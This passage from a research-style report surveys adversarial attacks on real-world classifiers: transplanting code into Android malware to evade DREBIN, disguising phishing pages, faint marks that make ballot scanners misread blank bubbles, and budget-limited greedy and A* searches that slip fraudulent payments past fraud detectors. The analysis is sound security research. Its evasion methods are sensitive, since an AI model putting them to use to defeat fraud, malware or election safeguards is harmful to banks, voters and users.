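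Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, list four things that an attack on a real object has to specify:

- Available transformations are the edits that the attacker can make, such as adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics are the functions that must survive, such as the malicious behaviour of the app.
- Plausibility means that the result looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
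- Robustness to preprocessing means that the changes survive routine cleaning, such as a tool that strips out unused code.

Together these constraints determine the feasible set S(x). Edits also have side effects. To add one harmless-looking feature to an app, such as a particular screen, the attacker must also add the code that the screen depends on. That code has features of its own, some of which may make the app look more malicious. If δ is the intended change and η is the side effect, the detector receives x + δ + η.

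Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack on DREBIN, a linear detector of Android malware, using about 170,000 apps. Their program copied working pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones. It placed each piece behind a condition that is always false but hard for an analysis tool to resolve, so the new code never runs and the malware works as before. It chose the pieces that lowered the detector's score most, counting the features they added as side effects, and allowed each piece to add at most one new permission.

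They also attacked a hardened version of DREBIN, which spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Evading it takes more than 50 changes on average, so an evaluator who allowed only 20, as one earlier study did, would probably have judged it fairly safe. But one transplant can add many features at once. The attack evaded both versions whenever the transplant software ran without an error, usually with less than 100 seconds of code injection per app. The altered apps were also similar in size and complexity whichever version they had to evade, so counting features had overstated the attacker's extra effort.

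Hardening also made the detector catch fewer malicious apps before any attack. Of the 5,952 in the test set, the plain detector caught 5,330 and the hardened one caught 4,108.

The attacker in this experiment knew everything about the detector, and the 100 seconds exclude the work of building the transplant tool, which may be the larger expense. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) quotes the head of AI at the security firm Sophos, who said that the expensive part of an attack is not the optimisation but engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious signature.

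### What attackers have been caught doing

Apruzzese and colleagues wanted to know whether criminals use the methods that researchers study. They searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Next, they turned to a security company whose phishing detector uses image classifiers to recognise web pages that imitate well-known brands.

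In July 2022 this detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of them, until they had found 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to evade it. The most common tricks were to restyle the company's name (25 pages), blur its logo (23) or crop the image (20). Another 16 pages left the name out. None of these tricks requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used similar ones against text-recognition software for decades.

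The paper's title is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. Apruzzese and colleagues said in a 2023 presentation that they couldn't prove the claim yet, because you can't tell from a finished page how its maker chose the changes. The sample also contains only pages that left the detector unsure, so it excludes any page disguised well enough for the detector to confidently classify it as harmless.

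Their account of Facebook's defences gives another reason to doubt that gradients would help much. The content classifier, which researchers normally attack, is the last of four layers. The first three check for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual activity. A spammer who gets blocked typically can't tell which layer was responsible, and using a program to send thousands of test queries is the kind of automated behaviour the first layer checks for.

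Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners used the fewest queries, 320, while the third-placed entrant used 608. But the winners were a team of two and finished on day 42, whereas the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners spent some of that time waiting to see how others did, so they worked less than the dates suggest. Still, the query count is a poor measure of the labour and skill involved.

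Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used images as test data, and only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion. More than a quarter did not mention economics, and they counted just three that gave a cost in dollars.

More recent work mostly supports them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks a powerful research tool but impractical against real network intrusion detectors, because outsiders can't see the gradients and the features constrain one another. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that query-only attacks work less well on commercial image services than research papers had suggested. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out that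 academics staged some famous "real-world" cases, and that it isn't obvious which criminals would want to repeat them.

However, the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), cyberattacks on machine-learning systems are much more frequent than many practitioners realise. Attackers can also optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the best ones and repeats.

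### A ballot that has to look blank

The closest thing to the example that Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find comes from elections. Most American voters fill in bubbles on paper ballots. Scanners read the ballots, and some researchers have proposed using neural networks to classify the bubbles. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) imagine an attacker who has broken into a company that prints ballots. The attacker adds faint marks to one candidate's empty bubble so that the classifier reads it as filled. Voters will look at that bubble, so it has to appear blank.

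The attacker could plausibly know the classifier too, because voluntary federal guidelines require manufacturers to publish how their machines classify marks. Blank bubbles are all supposed to be identical, so one successful pattern can be reused on every ballot.

An attack that succeeds only 10% of the time can change the result of an election, even though a classifier that withstood 90% of attacks would be far ahead of other classifiers on an image benchmark. Suppose that in a race with 10,000 voters, 4,500 choose Smith, 4,300 choose Jones and 1,200 leave the race blank. Every ballot has a doctored bubble for Jones, and the classifier misreads 10% of them. Jones gains 120 votes from the blank ballots. On 450 of Smith's ballots, the machine detects two votes and returns the ballot. If 30% of those voters submit it anyway, Smith loses 135 votes, and Jones wins by 4,420 to 4,365. The margin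 and error rates come from an example by Mahmood and colleagues.

Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, calculate how many ballots the attacker has to alter. If p is the leading candidate's share of all ballots and Δ is the margin, the attacker has an even chance once the altered share reaches

Δ / (1 + Δ − p)

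For Smith and Jones, this is 0.02/0.57, or about 350 ballots. A 95% chance requires about 620 ballots. Both figures assume that the classifier misreads every altered bubble and that officials discard every ballot with two votes.

Kamal and colleagues printed and scanned 144,000 altered bubbles. To decide how much alteration would go unnoticed, they showed printed examples to six election security experts and set a separate limit for each type of attack by majority vote. The table gives the share of bubbles that four classifiers read correctly at those limits, first as digital files and then after printing and scanning.

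| Classifier | L_∞, digital / printed | L_1, digital / printed | L_2, digital / printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (linear) | 50% / 58% | 50% / 60% | 50% / 55% |
| VGG-16 | 0% / 100% | 50% / 71% | 0% / 95% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% / 100% | 0% / 97% | 0% / 99% |
| CaiT | 50% / 54% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |

Half the test bubbles were blank and half were filled. A classifier that scores 50% has often read every bubble, blank or filled, as a vote, which is enough for this attack to succeed.

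The digital results predict the printed ones poorly. ResNet-20 failed completely on the digital files, but printing and scanning removed almost all of the attack's effect. The L_∞ attack was among the strongest against VGG-16 on the digital files but useless after printing, when L_1 did best. Printing corresponds to preprocessing in the list by Pierazzi and colleagues, and an L_p limit on the digital file doesn't account for it.

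Both teams trained their own classifiers and did not attack any voting machine in use. A hand count would also expose the fraud, since the doctored bubbles look blank. The ballots show that a real attacker could need to keep the change nearly invisible, but much of the attacker's cost would be in compromising the printer, and no norm measures that cost.

### What the L_p problem is good for

Defenders of L_p research can argue that it sets a minimal test. An attacker who is free to make large changes can also make small ones, so a classifier that fails on small changes can hardly be safe against a stronger attacker. This argument works well for digital images, but for other objects it holds only if the attacker can make the small change in a real object. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on a real object requires an evasion in feature space that respects the attacker's constraints,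 but that such an evasion doesn't guarantee a real attack. For example, a detector may fail on a combination of features that no working app could have. Passing the test also gives little assurance, as the lines drawn across MNIST digits showed.

A minimal test should also be possible to pass without much loss elsewhere, but many defences against L_p perturbations raise the error rate on unaltered inputs. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the classifier gets the input wrong. A higher error rate makes this attack more likely to succeed, so they conclude that a defence that raises it should count as making a system less secure unless there is evidence otherwise.

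Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point, and the paper prints his view separately. What matters for security, he argued, is whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between classifiers, more than how many there are. He would choose between classifiers by estimating how often an attacker will be present. If a share q of inputs come from an attacker,

expected error = (1 − q) × error on ordinary inputs + q × error on attacked inputs

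In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a robust classifier was the better choice only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of inputs. In the leaderboard figures that Bunzel collected, the most robust CIFAR-10 model breaks even with the best ordinary one at about 7%, assuming the ordinary model fails on every attacked image. The formula counts all mistakes equally, so a robust classifier could be the better choice at a lower attack rate if a missed attack does much more harm than a false alarm.

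Another argument for L_p research is that its rules are precise. Anyone can check whether a change to a picture stays within ε, but no formula can determine whether the change preserves the picture's content. This precision allowed later researchers to show that 18 published defences were weaker than reported. It also makes certification possible, which is especially important because measuring L_p robustness exactly is NP-hard in general.

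A proof is a security guarantee only if it covers everything the attacker can do. For the fraudulent payment, a proof that covered only single changes would not rule out the $22 combination of email and card. For a ballot classifier, a proof that covered every change too faint for voters to see would be useful, but it would have to cover several norms at once and hold after printing.

The remaining reason for L_p research is to find out what networks learn, not to improve security. Szegedy and colleagues studied small changes for this reason, and Gilmer and colleagues endorse it. They cite an experiment on artificial data in which an adversary could reliably find errors near ordinary inputs even though the classifier made fewer than one mistake in 100 million. The classifiers in that experiment were already close to the best L_2 robustness possible at their error rates, so they could become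 much more robust only by making fewer ordinary mistakes. Nobody had shown that the same is true for photographs.

Researchers chose the L_p problem as a toy problem because it was easy to evaluate, and they hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues write that by 2018 the best solutions amounted to training directly on the L_p test and did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack. Goodfellow still thought such basic research might later prove useful for security.

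## How does a cost-bounded attack on tabular data work?

A bank records a payment as a row in a table, whose columns hold very different kinds of data, such as an amount in dollars, a card type and an email domain. Kireev and colleagues argued in a 2022 paper that L_p bounds make little sense for such data, and that a limit on the attacker's spending should replace them. They also built an attack that works within such a limit. It works on any classifier that returns a score, but it lacks the guarantees of the 2005 and 2010 search methods, which applied only to linear classifiers and those with a convex region.

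### Is an iPhone close to an Android phone?

Suppose a fraudster wants to get a $200 payment from an Android phone past a detector. Raising the amount to $201 is a small change by any measure, but there is no obvious way to measure a switch to an iPhone. The size of the change may not matter anyway. The bank should worry more about a conspicuous change that lets the fraudster take $2,000 than about a subtle one that yields $200.

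Most classifiers store a category using one-hot encoding, which has one position for each possible value, with a 1 in the position that applies and 0 in the rest. Swapping an Android phone for an iPhone changes two positions by 1 each, so the L_1 distance is 2. Every other device swap also has a distance of 2, regardless of the new device's price.

Attacks designed for images may produce invalid values when applied to tabular data. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) describes a test of one such attack, HopSkipJump, on records of network traffic. The entries for the state of a connection should have been 0 or 1, but the attack produced values as high as 247,739. A constrained version of the attack produced valid records.

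Attacks on tabular data also differ in their value to the attacker. In their conference slides, Kireev and colleagues contrast two altered photographs of a panda, which are worth the same to an attacker, with two payments that are identical except for their amounts, $267 and $28. A benchmark that counts successes treats the two payments alike, although the larger one brings in over nine times as much.

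### What a price list can express

Kireev and colleagues require only that the cost function c(x, x′) is never negative and that it is zero only if nothing changes. Costs can therefore differ between categories, or between raising and lowering a value, which an L_p distance can't reproduce. In the slides, three replacements for one email domain cost $0.02, $0.50 and $6.

A price can also depend on the starting point, so that the same improvement costs more for some people than for others. Their example is credit piggybacking, in which someone with an excellent credit record lets a stranger share their account for a fee. They assume that scores run from 0 to 1 and that each purchase moves the buyer's score halfway to 1. If one purchase costs C, raising a score from x to x′ costs

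c(x, x′) = C · log₂ [ (1 − x) / (1 − x′) ]

Going from 0.5 to 0.75 takes one purchase, as does going from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first improvement is five times as large. The paper concedes that this isn't fully realistic, since nobody outside the credit agencies knows exactly how the scores work.

Under a budget, an attacker who spends money on one change also has less left for others. With a budget of $60, a fraudster who has spent $20 on a card has only $40 left for a device. Some earlier work on decision trees instead limited each feature separately, so an attacker could change every feature up to its limit at once.

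Other researchers have also weighted features unequally. The review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) identifies 61 different attacks, including one that adapts Carlini and Wagner's method to favour features that are easy to alter. Weighting each feature is still less flexible than setting a cost for each change.

### Evasion as a route through a graph

With arbitrary costs and categorical features, an attacker can't simply follow a gradient to the boundary. In 2018, Kulynych and colleagues instead treated evasion as a search through a graph, which is a network of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Each node is a feasible version of the input, so the search can never return an impossible one. An edge joins two versions if the attacker can turn one into the other in a single step, such as changing one feature. Each edge is labeled with the cost of its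 step. The MAC is the lowest total cost of any path from the original input to a version that passes.

These graphs can be enormous. The Twitter-bot detector in the experiments used 11 numeric features, each divided into 20 ranges, and a list of up to six apps. That allows up to about 10^16 versions of one account. The attacker therefore builds the graph during the search, generating a version's neighbours only when the search reaches that version.

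The simplest exact method is uniform-cost search, which examines versions in order of cost until one passes. It finds the MAC whatever the costs are, but may have to examine a huge number of low-cost versions that fail. The A* algorithm, a standard method for route planning, avoids some of that work. For each version, it adds the cost so far to a lower bound on the remaining cost, and examines the version with the lowest total first.

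Suppose the payment from the beginning of the report starts with a score of 5.5 instead of 4.5. The available changes are the same as before. A new email domain costs $2 and lowers the score by 1, a new card costs $20 and lowers it by 4, and a new device costs $50 and lowers it by 6. Changing both the email domain and the card is no longer enough to evade the classifier.

We can get a lower bound by assuming that the attacker can buy any change in any quantity, including fractions. Changing the email domain is the cheapest option at $2 per point, so closing a gap of 5.5 points would cost at least $11. In reality the attacker can make that change only once, so the actual cost may be higher, but $11 is still a valid lower bound.

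| Version | Spent | Score | Least still to spend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no changes | $0 | 5.5 | $11 | $11 |
| email | $2 | 4.5 | $9 | $11 |
| card | $20 | 1.5 | $3 | $23 |
| email and card | $22 | 0.5 | $1 | $23 |
| device | $50 | −0.5 | $0 | $50 |
| email and device | $52 | −1.5 | $0 | $52 |
| card and device | $70 | −4.5 | $0 | $70 |
| all three | $72 | −5.5 | $0 | $72 |

A* checks the table's rows in order and stops at the device row, which passes. Every total is a lower bound, and the remaining totals are all above $50, so no cheaper evasion is possible. With only eight versions, this saves no work over uniform-cost search, but in a large graph it can rule out whole regions.

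### When the answer is provably the cheapest

The guarantee holds as long as the lower bound never exceeds the true remaining cost. Kulynych and colleagues prove that this is so under two conditions:

- The price of each edge is the distance between the two versions it joins, under some norm. The norm can give features different weights.
- The attacker can calculate the distance from any version to the classifier's boundary under the same norm, or a lower bound on it, in a continuous space that contains every feasible version.

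Write r(x) for that distance and x* for the cheapest evasion. Then

r(x) ≤ ‖x − x*‖ ≤ cost of the cheapest route from x to x*

The first inequality holds because the continuous space includes x* along with many versions that the attacker can't produce. The second holds because a route through several points can't be shorter than the straight line between its endpoints.

For a linear classifier with feature weights v, r(x) is easy to calculate. If edges have L_p prices, r(x) is |f(x)| / ‖v‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. With the weighted L_1 prices of the payment example, it is the score divided by the highest ratio of score change to price, which gives the $11 above. The calculation takes much more computation for neural networks, and existing methods cover only L_p norms. The attacker also has to know the classifier's weights.

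The guarantee for A* depends on norms, although Kulynych and colleagues introduced the graph partly to allow costs that don't come from norms. If raising a feature has a higher cost than lowering it, for example, no norm can represent the costs, and the attacker needs another safe lower bound or must return to uniform-cost search.

They tested the method on 41 Twitter accounts that a linear classifier with 88% accuracy had labeled, correctly or incorrectly, as bots. Moving a feature to a neighbouring range, or adding or removing an app, counted as one change. On average, 2.2 changes were enough to evade the classifier, and 3.9 made it at least 75% confident that the account belonged to a human. A* examined up to 32 times fewer versions of an account than uniform-cost search.

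The true MAC was up to 26 times the distance to the boundary in continuous space, and up to 486 times for the 75% target. An evaluator who ignored which accounts were possible would have greatly underestimated the attacker's costs.

Only 38% to 74% of the lowest-cost evasions fooled four other classifiers trained on the same data, compared with 84% to 100% of the high-confidence ones. A spammer who can't see the real classifier may therefore have to make more changes than the MAC implies.

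Another test used dollar prices and let the attacker buy only tweets, replies, likes and retweets. An evasion existed for 70% of the accounts, at an average cost of $35.70. For the high-confidence target, the figures were 19% and $57.60. These averages exclude accounts with no possible evasion, so they make the classifier look cheaper to evade than it was.

Giving up the guarantee of minimum cost made little difference to the cost of the evasions found. If the attacker multiplies the lower bound by a number k, the search runs faster but may return an evasion that costs up to k times the MAC. With k = 5, it ran about a thousand times faster, and every basic evasion it found had the minimum cost. Every basic evasion found by hill climbing, which keeps only the best candidate at each step, also had the minimum cost. For the high-confidence target, the evasions found by hill climbing cost at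 most 1.2 times the minimum.

Hill climbing also worked where no useful lower bound was available. Someone watching an encrypted connection can often guess which website a person is visiting from its pattern of data packets. Kulynych and colleagues let the visitor disguise the pattern by adding dummy packets, at a cost of one unit each. The search fooled the watcher's classifier on all 577 visits they tried, with 12 extra packets on average, while existing defences added as many as 3,000. The comparison favours the search, which could test each change against the classifier it had to fool, but much of the usual padding was unnecessary against that classifier.

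### The greedy attack

Kireev and colleagues adopted the same graph and a search much like hill climbing, which they call Universal Greedy. From the current version v, the attacker considers every version t that differs in one feature and fits the budget, and moves to the one with the highest value of

[ f(v) − f(t) ] / c(v, t)

The attacker chooses each change by how much it lowers the fraud score per dollar, and repeats this step until a version passes or no affordable options remain. The method needs only the classifier's scores, so it works on decision trees, which have no useful gradient, as well as on neural networks. For a continuous feature such as income, the attacker tries values on a grid. A coarse grid speeds up the search but may miss a cheaper evasion between two grid points.

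On the original payment, with a score of 4.5, the greedy attack chooses the email domain and then the card, which is the cheapest evasion at $22. If the score starts at 5.5, it goes wrong:

| Step | Email, points per $ | Card, points per $ | Device, points per $ | Choice | Total spent | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.12 | email | $2 | 4.5 |
| 2 | – | 0.20 | 0.12 | card | $22 | 0.5 |
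| 3 | – | – | 0.12 | device | $72 | −5.5 |

The attacker spends $72, although the device alone would have worked for $50. The email and card looked like good value but were unnecessary. A spammer in the 2004 model can make the same mistake by picking the best-value words first.

The error is more serious with a budget of $60. After buying the email and the card, the attacker can't afford the device. Undoing the email change leaves only the card, with a score of 1.5, and the device is still out of reach. The attack stops there, and an evaluator who relied on it would conclude that the payment was safe from anyone with $60. A search that kept several candidates in reserve could return to the device.

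### Three data sets and three kinds of model

The experiments covered Twitter bots, card fraud and home loans:

| Data | Size | What the attacker can change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | over 3,400 accounts | likes, retweets, tweets, replies | number of followers |
| Card fraud | about 600,000 payments | card type, email domain, device type | amount of the payment |
| Home loans | about 300,000 applicants | 28 of 33 features, such as income and phone number | amount of the loan |

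Kireev and colleagues attacked three models: logistic regression (a linear model), gradient-boosted decision trees (which add up the outputs of many small trees), and TabNet (a neural network for tabular data). The table shows how often the greedy attack succeeded, averaged over the three models. In the break-even column, the attacker will spend anything up to the gain, so τ = 0.

| Data | Lower budget | Higher budget | Break-even | No limit |
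|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 45.3% ($10) | 56.6% ($30) | 56.2% | 68.2% |
| Twitter bots | 80.2% ($1,000) | 85.4% ($10,000) | 21.6% | 87.0% |

In the card-fraud experiment, a new device type cost 10 cents, a new email domain 20 cents and a new card $20. An attacker with $10 can't buy a card, so the 45.3% success rate came from changes worth at most 30 cents. The attacker could make exactly the same changes with a budget of $1 or $3.

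All three changes together cost $20.30, so a $30 budget is already as good as an unlimited one. Extra money therefore can't explain why the success rate rises to 68.2% in the last column. When the search kept 10 or 100 candidates instead of one, the success rates without a limit were 56.0% and 56.5%, which are easier to believe because they are almost the same as with $30.

For Twitter bots, the success rate falls sharply when the attacker has to break even. The model effectively values each follower at $1, because it counts a follower as one unit of gain and subtracts costs in dollars. An attacker can therefore spend at most $50 on a bot with 50 followers without losing money. At that valuation, most of the evasions that an attacker with $1,000 could afford would lose money.

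The attack's success rate varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. On card fraud, it was at least 50 percentage points lower against logistic regression than against TabNet. But logistic regression classified only 62% of payments correctly, compared with 77% for TabNet and 83% for the trees, so a bank would gain little by switching to it.

### Against gradient descent and exact search

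Kireev and colleagues also compared the greedy attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method for images. They adapted PGD to use prices as weights and to convert its fractional outputs back into valid categories, and ran it with 100 and 1,000 steps. On card fraud, the greedy attack succeeded more often at every cost limit they tried, and its evasions cost less.

Greedy search has an advantage here because all three features the attacker can change are categorical. PGD may finish with, say, 0.6 of one card type and 0.4 of another, and the nearest real card may not evade the classifier. The paper acknowledges that the comparison isn't fully like for like, since no earlier attack used its cost model. The comparison also covers only TabNet, because PGD needs a gradient. It shows that an image attack adapted to include prices is a poor test when the attacker changes categorical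 features, but it is weaker evidence for tables with many continuous features.

On TabNet, the greedy attacker spent on average 1.03 times the minimum cost found by uniform-cost search. Over all three models, the average was 1.80 times the minimum and the median was exactly 1, so at least half of the evasions cost the minimum. For a few payments, though, the attacker spent over 100 times the minimum.

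The price list explains those outliers. A ratio above 100 is possible only if the attacker bought a $20 card when a change costing 10 or 20 cents would have been enough. The attacker wastes about $20, which hardly matters on a $500 payment, but a defender trying to measure the MAC would report that a payment costs $20 to disguise when the real figure is 10 cents.

Keeping more candidates during the search didn't raise the success rate. With a $10 budget, the rate was 45.3% whether the search kept 1, 10 or 100 candidates, and with $30 it varied by less than one percentage point. Other ways of ranking the candidates did slightly worse on card fraud and about equally well on Twitter bots. These results depend on short routes. A payment with three changeable features leaves few opportunities for the kind of mistake in the example, and the comparison with exact search doesn't include the home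 loans, where the attacker can combine changes to up to 28 features.

### What a profit of $125 assumes

In card fraud, attackers made an average profit of $125 per successful evasion of TabNet, compared with about $10 for the least vulnerable model. For home loans, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000.

The gain in these calculations is the full payment. Because the disguise never costs more than $20.30, the profit depends mostly on the size of the payments. It excludes the cost of searching, failed attempts, and anything the thief loses afterwards, such as a discount on stolen goods or a payment that the bank reverses. A thief who spends $20 to disguise a $145 payment makes $125 by this measure, but only $52.50 after selling the goods for half their value.

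The home-loan figure is even further from a real profit, because it counts the whole loan as a gain, as if the borrower never made a repayment. That might be reasonable for a fraudster who plans to disappear with the money, but not for an applicant who exaggerates their income and then pays the mortgage.

The estimates still support a weaker conclusion. Most payments are worth far more than the 30 cents it costs to change the email and device in this model, so the result would hold despite large errors in the gain. It is more sensitive to errors in the prices, which were rough estimates.

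### A new objective with an old rule inside it

Kireev and colleagues present their utility-bounded objective as new. Under this objective, the attacker requires a profit of at least τ. With τ = 0, it is nearly the same as the stopping rule that Dalvi and colleagues published in 2004, in which a spammer disguises a message only if the cheapest disguise costs less than the gain. Kireev and colleagues cite Lowd and Meek but not Dalvi and colleagues, although two of them had worked on a 2018 paper by Kulynych and colleagues that discussed the 2004 method.

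The objective is new in setting a separate limit for each example. Dalvi and colleagues gave every delivered spam the same value, so their rule sets one limit for all messages. The margin τ is also new, as is using the individual limits to train a classifier. Earlier research on strategic classification, which studies people who change their features to get a favourable decision, also weighed gains against costs, but usually with the same gain for everyone.

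The spammer of 2004 also maximises profit, but because every delivered spam earns the same amount, the most profitable disguise is the cheapest one. The utility-bounded attacker accepts any evasion that leaves enough profit, even if a cheaper one exists. If the payment with a score of 5.5 is worth $100, the greedy attacker spends $72 and accepts a profit of $28, although changing only the device would have left $50. Kireev and colleagues also tried an attacker who maximises profit within a fixed budget, and in preliminary experiments the results were close to those of the cost-bounded attack.

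### Do prices add up?

The greedy attack treats the cost of a disguise as the sum of the costs of its parts. This is wrong when purchases are bundled or when a fraudster reuses one purchase in several attacks. For example, a $50 device used for ten payments costs $5 per payment, but a cost function that evaluates each payment separately counts the full $50 every time.

The graph doesn't need this assumption. Kulynych and colleagues let an edge stand for any transformation, so a bundle could be a single edge that changes three features at once. Kireev and colleagues let each edge change only one feature, for simplicity.

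They also treat the features as independent and say they avoided ones that depend on each other, but their list for home loans appears to include three that do. These yes-or-no features record whether the applicant's registered city differs from their home city, whether the registered city differs from their work city, and whether the home city differs from the work city. If two of the answers are no, all three cities are the same, so the third answer must also be no. An attack that starts from three noes and spends $100 to change one therefore produces a combination that no real applicant could have.

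Many features in financial data are linked in this way. The monthly payment on a $10,000 loan at 12% interest is about $332 over three years and $222 over five, so an applicant who changes the term also changes the payment. Adding up a separate cost for each feature would count both changes, and an attack that treats the features as independent might change only one.

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much such links matter by attacking a neural network trained on loan records in two ways. When they ignored the rules during the attack and discarded invalid records afterwards, an average of 3.7 valid evasions remained. When they corrected the records during the attack and changed only features that a borrower could influence, they found 2,832. The classifier and the size of the permitted change were the same both times, so discarding invalid records at the end had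 made the classifier look almost invulnerable.

On the card-fraud data that Kireev and colleagues used, correcting the records also produced more valid evasions, but limiting the attacker to realistic features then reduced the number. *FraudBench*, however, doesn't put a price on changes. It limits them to an L_∞ distance of 0.1, and swapping one category for another changes two entries by 1 each, so its attacker can't buy a new card.

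*CaFA* (2025) describes a system that automatically finds rules that link features and hold throughout a database, then adjusts each altered record to obey them. "Cost-aware" in its title means that the attacks change few features by small amounts. A realistic attack would need to follow the rules and also account for the price of each change.

### Can the attacker change the gain?

The experiments also assume that no change to the input alters the gain. This is reasonable when a fraudster replaces an email address, but not when they change the payment amount, which is both a feature the classifier uses and the fraudster's reward.

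In a separate test on card fraud, Kireev and colleagues let the attacker change the transaction amount, at a cost of $1 for every $1 increase. Attacks on undefended classifiers were about as successful and profitable as when the amount was fixed, though results for defended classifiers became less regular. Kireev and colleagues conclude that assuming a fixed amount makes little difference.

Charging the attacker $1 for every $1 added to a payment makes this a mild test, because a larger amount may help the payment pass but can never make the attack more profitable. Someone paying with a stolen card doesn't have to supply the extra money. If the classifier would also pass a $200 payment at $2,000, the thief gains another $1,800 at no cost, which the experiment's pricing excludes.

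## Can a classifier be trained to withstand an attacker with a budget?

The adversary-aware spam filter of 2004 adjusted to attacks one move at a time, and the game between filter and spammer never reached a stable point. A defender can try to avoid this cycle by anticipating the attacker's response when choosing a classifier. Several groups developed this idea in the 2010s and kept the attacker's costs in their models, while most image researchers left them out.

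### The classifier moves first

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the other sees it before replying. Here the defender picks a classifier, and the attackers then alter their inputs to suit it. The defender's problem is

min over θ of [ Σ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) over legitimate inputs + Σ ℓ(f_θ(A_θ(x)), y) over malicious inputs ]

where θ stands for the classifier's settings and A_θ(x) is the attacker's best response, the version of x that serves the attacker best against that particular classifier. The defender can't treat the altered inputs as fixed data, because every adjustment to θ changes the replies.

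The min-max problem that Mądry and colleagues used for images has the same structure, but their attacker only wants to raise the defender's loss. A spammer wants the message delivered at little expense and doesn't care how confidently the filter misclassifies it.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, applied this structure to email. They had the filter move first because spammers can test a filter before they send anything. In their model a sender pays for changing a message in proportion to the squared L_2 distance, so small changes are almost free and large ones quickly become expensive. In the simplest version the sender's loss is just the filter's score, and the best response has an exact formula:

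x′ = x − w/ρ

Here w is the list of the filter's weights and ρ is the penalty for changing a message. The sender's reply lowers the score by ‖w‖²/ρ, so large weights help the sender. Suppose two features have weights 3 and 4, ρ is 10, and the filter blocks anything above 0. The sender can lower any score by 25/10 = 2.5, so a spam message that scored 2 gets through. If the filter halves both weights, the message scores only 1, but the sender can lower it by only 0.625, so the filter still blocks it. In Lowd and Meek's earlier experiments, the filter with larger weights was also easier to evade.

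Brückner and Scheffer trained their filters on 400 early emails at a time and tested them on later mail from four collections, some of it years newer. This is a better test than most because real spammers wrote the later messages. The best version beat ordinary logistic regression significantly in 57 comparisons and lost in 5. Against a filter from their earlier work, which assumes that both sides move at once, it won 16 and lost 14. On a collection that covered only about three months, it had little advantage. On the collection where they varied the amount of training data, the game-based filters' lead shrank as the data grew.

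Brückner and Scheffer chose the price ρ by tuning it on the training mail to make the filter accurate, not by estimating anyone's expenses. Mail also changes over the years for reasons unrelated to evasion, so some of the improvement may come from a generally more cautious filter.

### Books in the attic

People with no criminal intent also adapt to classifiers. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school used the number of books to select pupils, parents could buy books that nobody reads. In the paper's model, a "Jury" publishes a classifier, and a "Contestant" may then change, at a cost, before the Jury decides. The Jury wants to judge contestants as they were before they changed.

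The Contestant receives −1 if rejected and +1 if accepted, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains 2. It therefore makes the lowest-cost successful change only if that change costs less than 2. This is the 2004 stopping rule with the same gain for everyone.

Suppose a school wants pupils from homes with more than 50 books, and a place is worth the price of 20 books to any family. If the school sets the cut-off at 51, families with as few as 32 books will buy enough to qualify. If it sets the cut-off at 70, a family with 51 books will buy 19 more, but a family with 50 won't, because buying 20 isn't worthwhile. The school then selects exactly the pupils it wanted, but families with between 51 and 69 books have to buy more even though they already had enough to meet its original aim.

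Raising the bar works here because the cost is separable, meaning that it has the form

c(x, x′) = max{ 0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x) }

Each state has a assigned value, and the Contestant's cost of moving from one state to another is the difference between their values. For costs of this form, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that lets the Jury get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. For general costs, they prove that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise describes finding a global optimum as intractable.

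*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020), by Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, points out that separable costs are restrictive because, for any two versions of an input, changing at least one into the other must be free. If swapping an Android phone for an iPhone costs a fraudster something, the reverse swap must cost nothing. Their model drops this requirement, and people in it can value acceptance differently. Hardt and colleagues extend their algorithm to costs built from several separable functions, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of functions.

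They tested the method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and roughly estimated the revenue a spammer would lose by changing a review. For example, they assigned a high cost to removing a malware link because the link was the purpose of the message. Their classifier outperformed a standard one even when spammers did little gaming and the assumed costs were quite inaccurate.

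### Retraining until nothing new gets through

Neither approach suits an attacker who adds or removes whole words. Brückner and Scheffer's formula works only with features that can take any value, so its spammer may add 0.3 of a word. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) uses yes-or-no features instead. One of its attackers has a budget, B. This attacker looks for the lowest-cost evasion, uses it if it costs at most B, and otherwise sends the original input.

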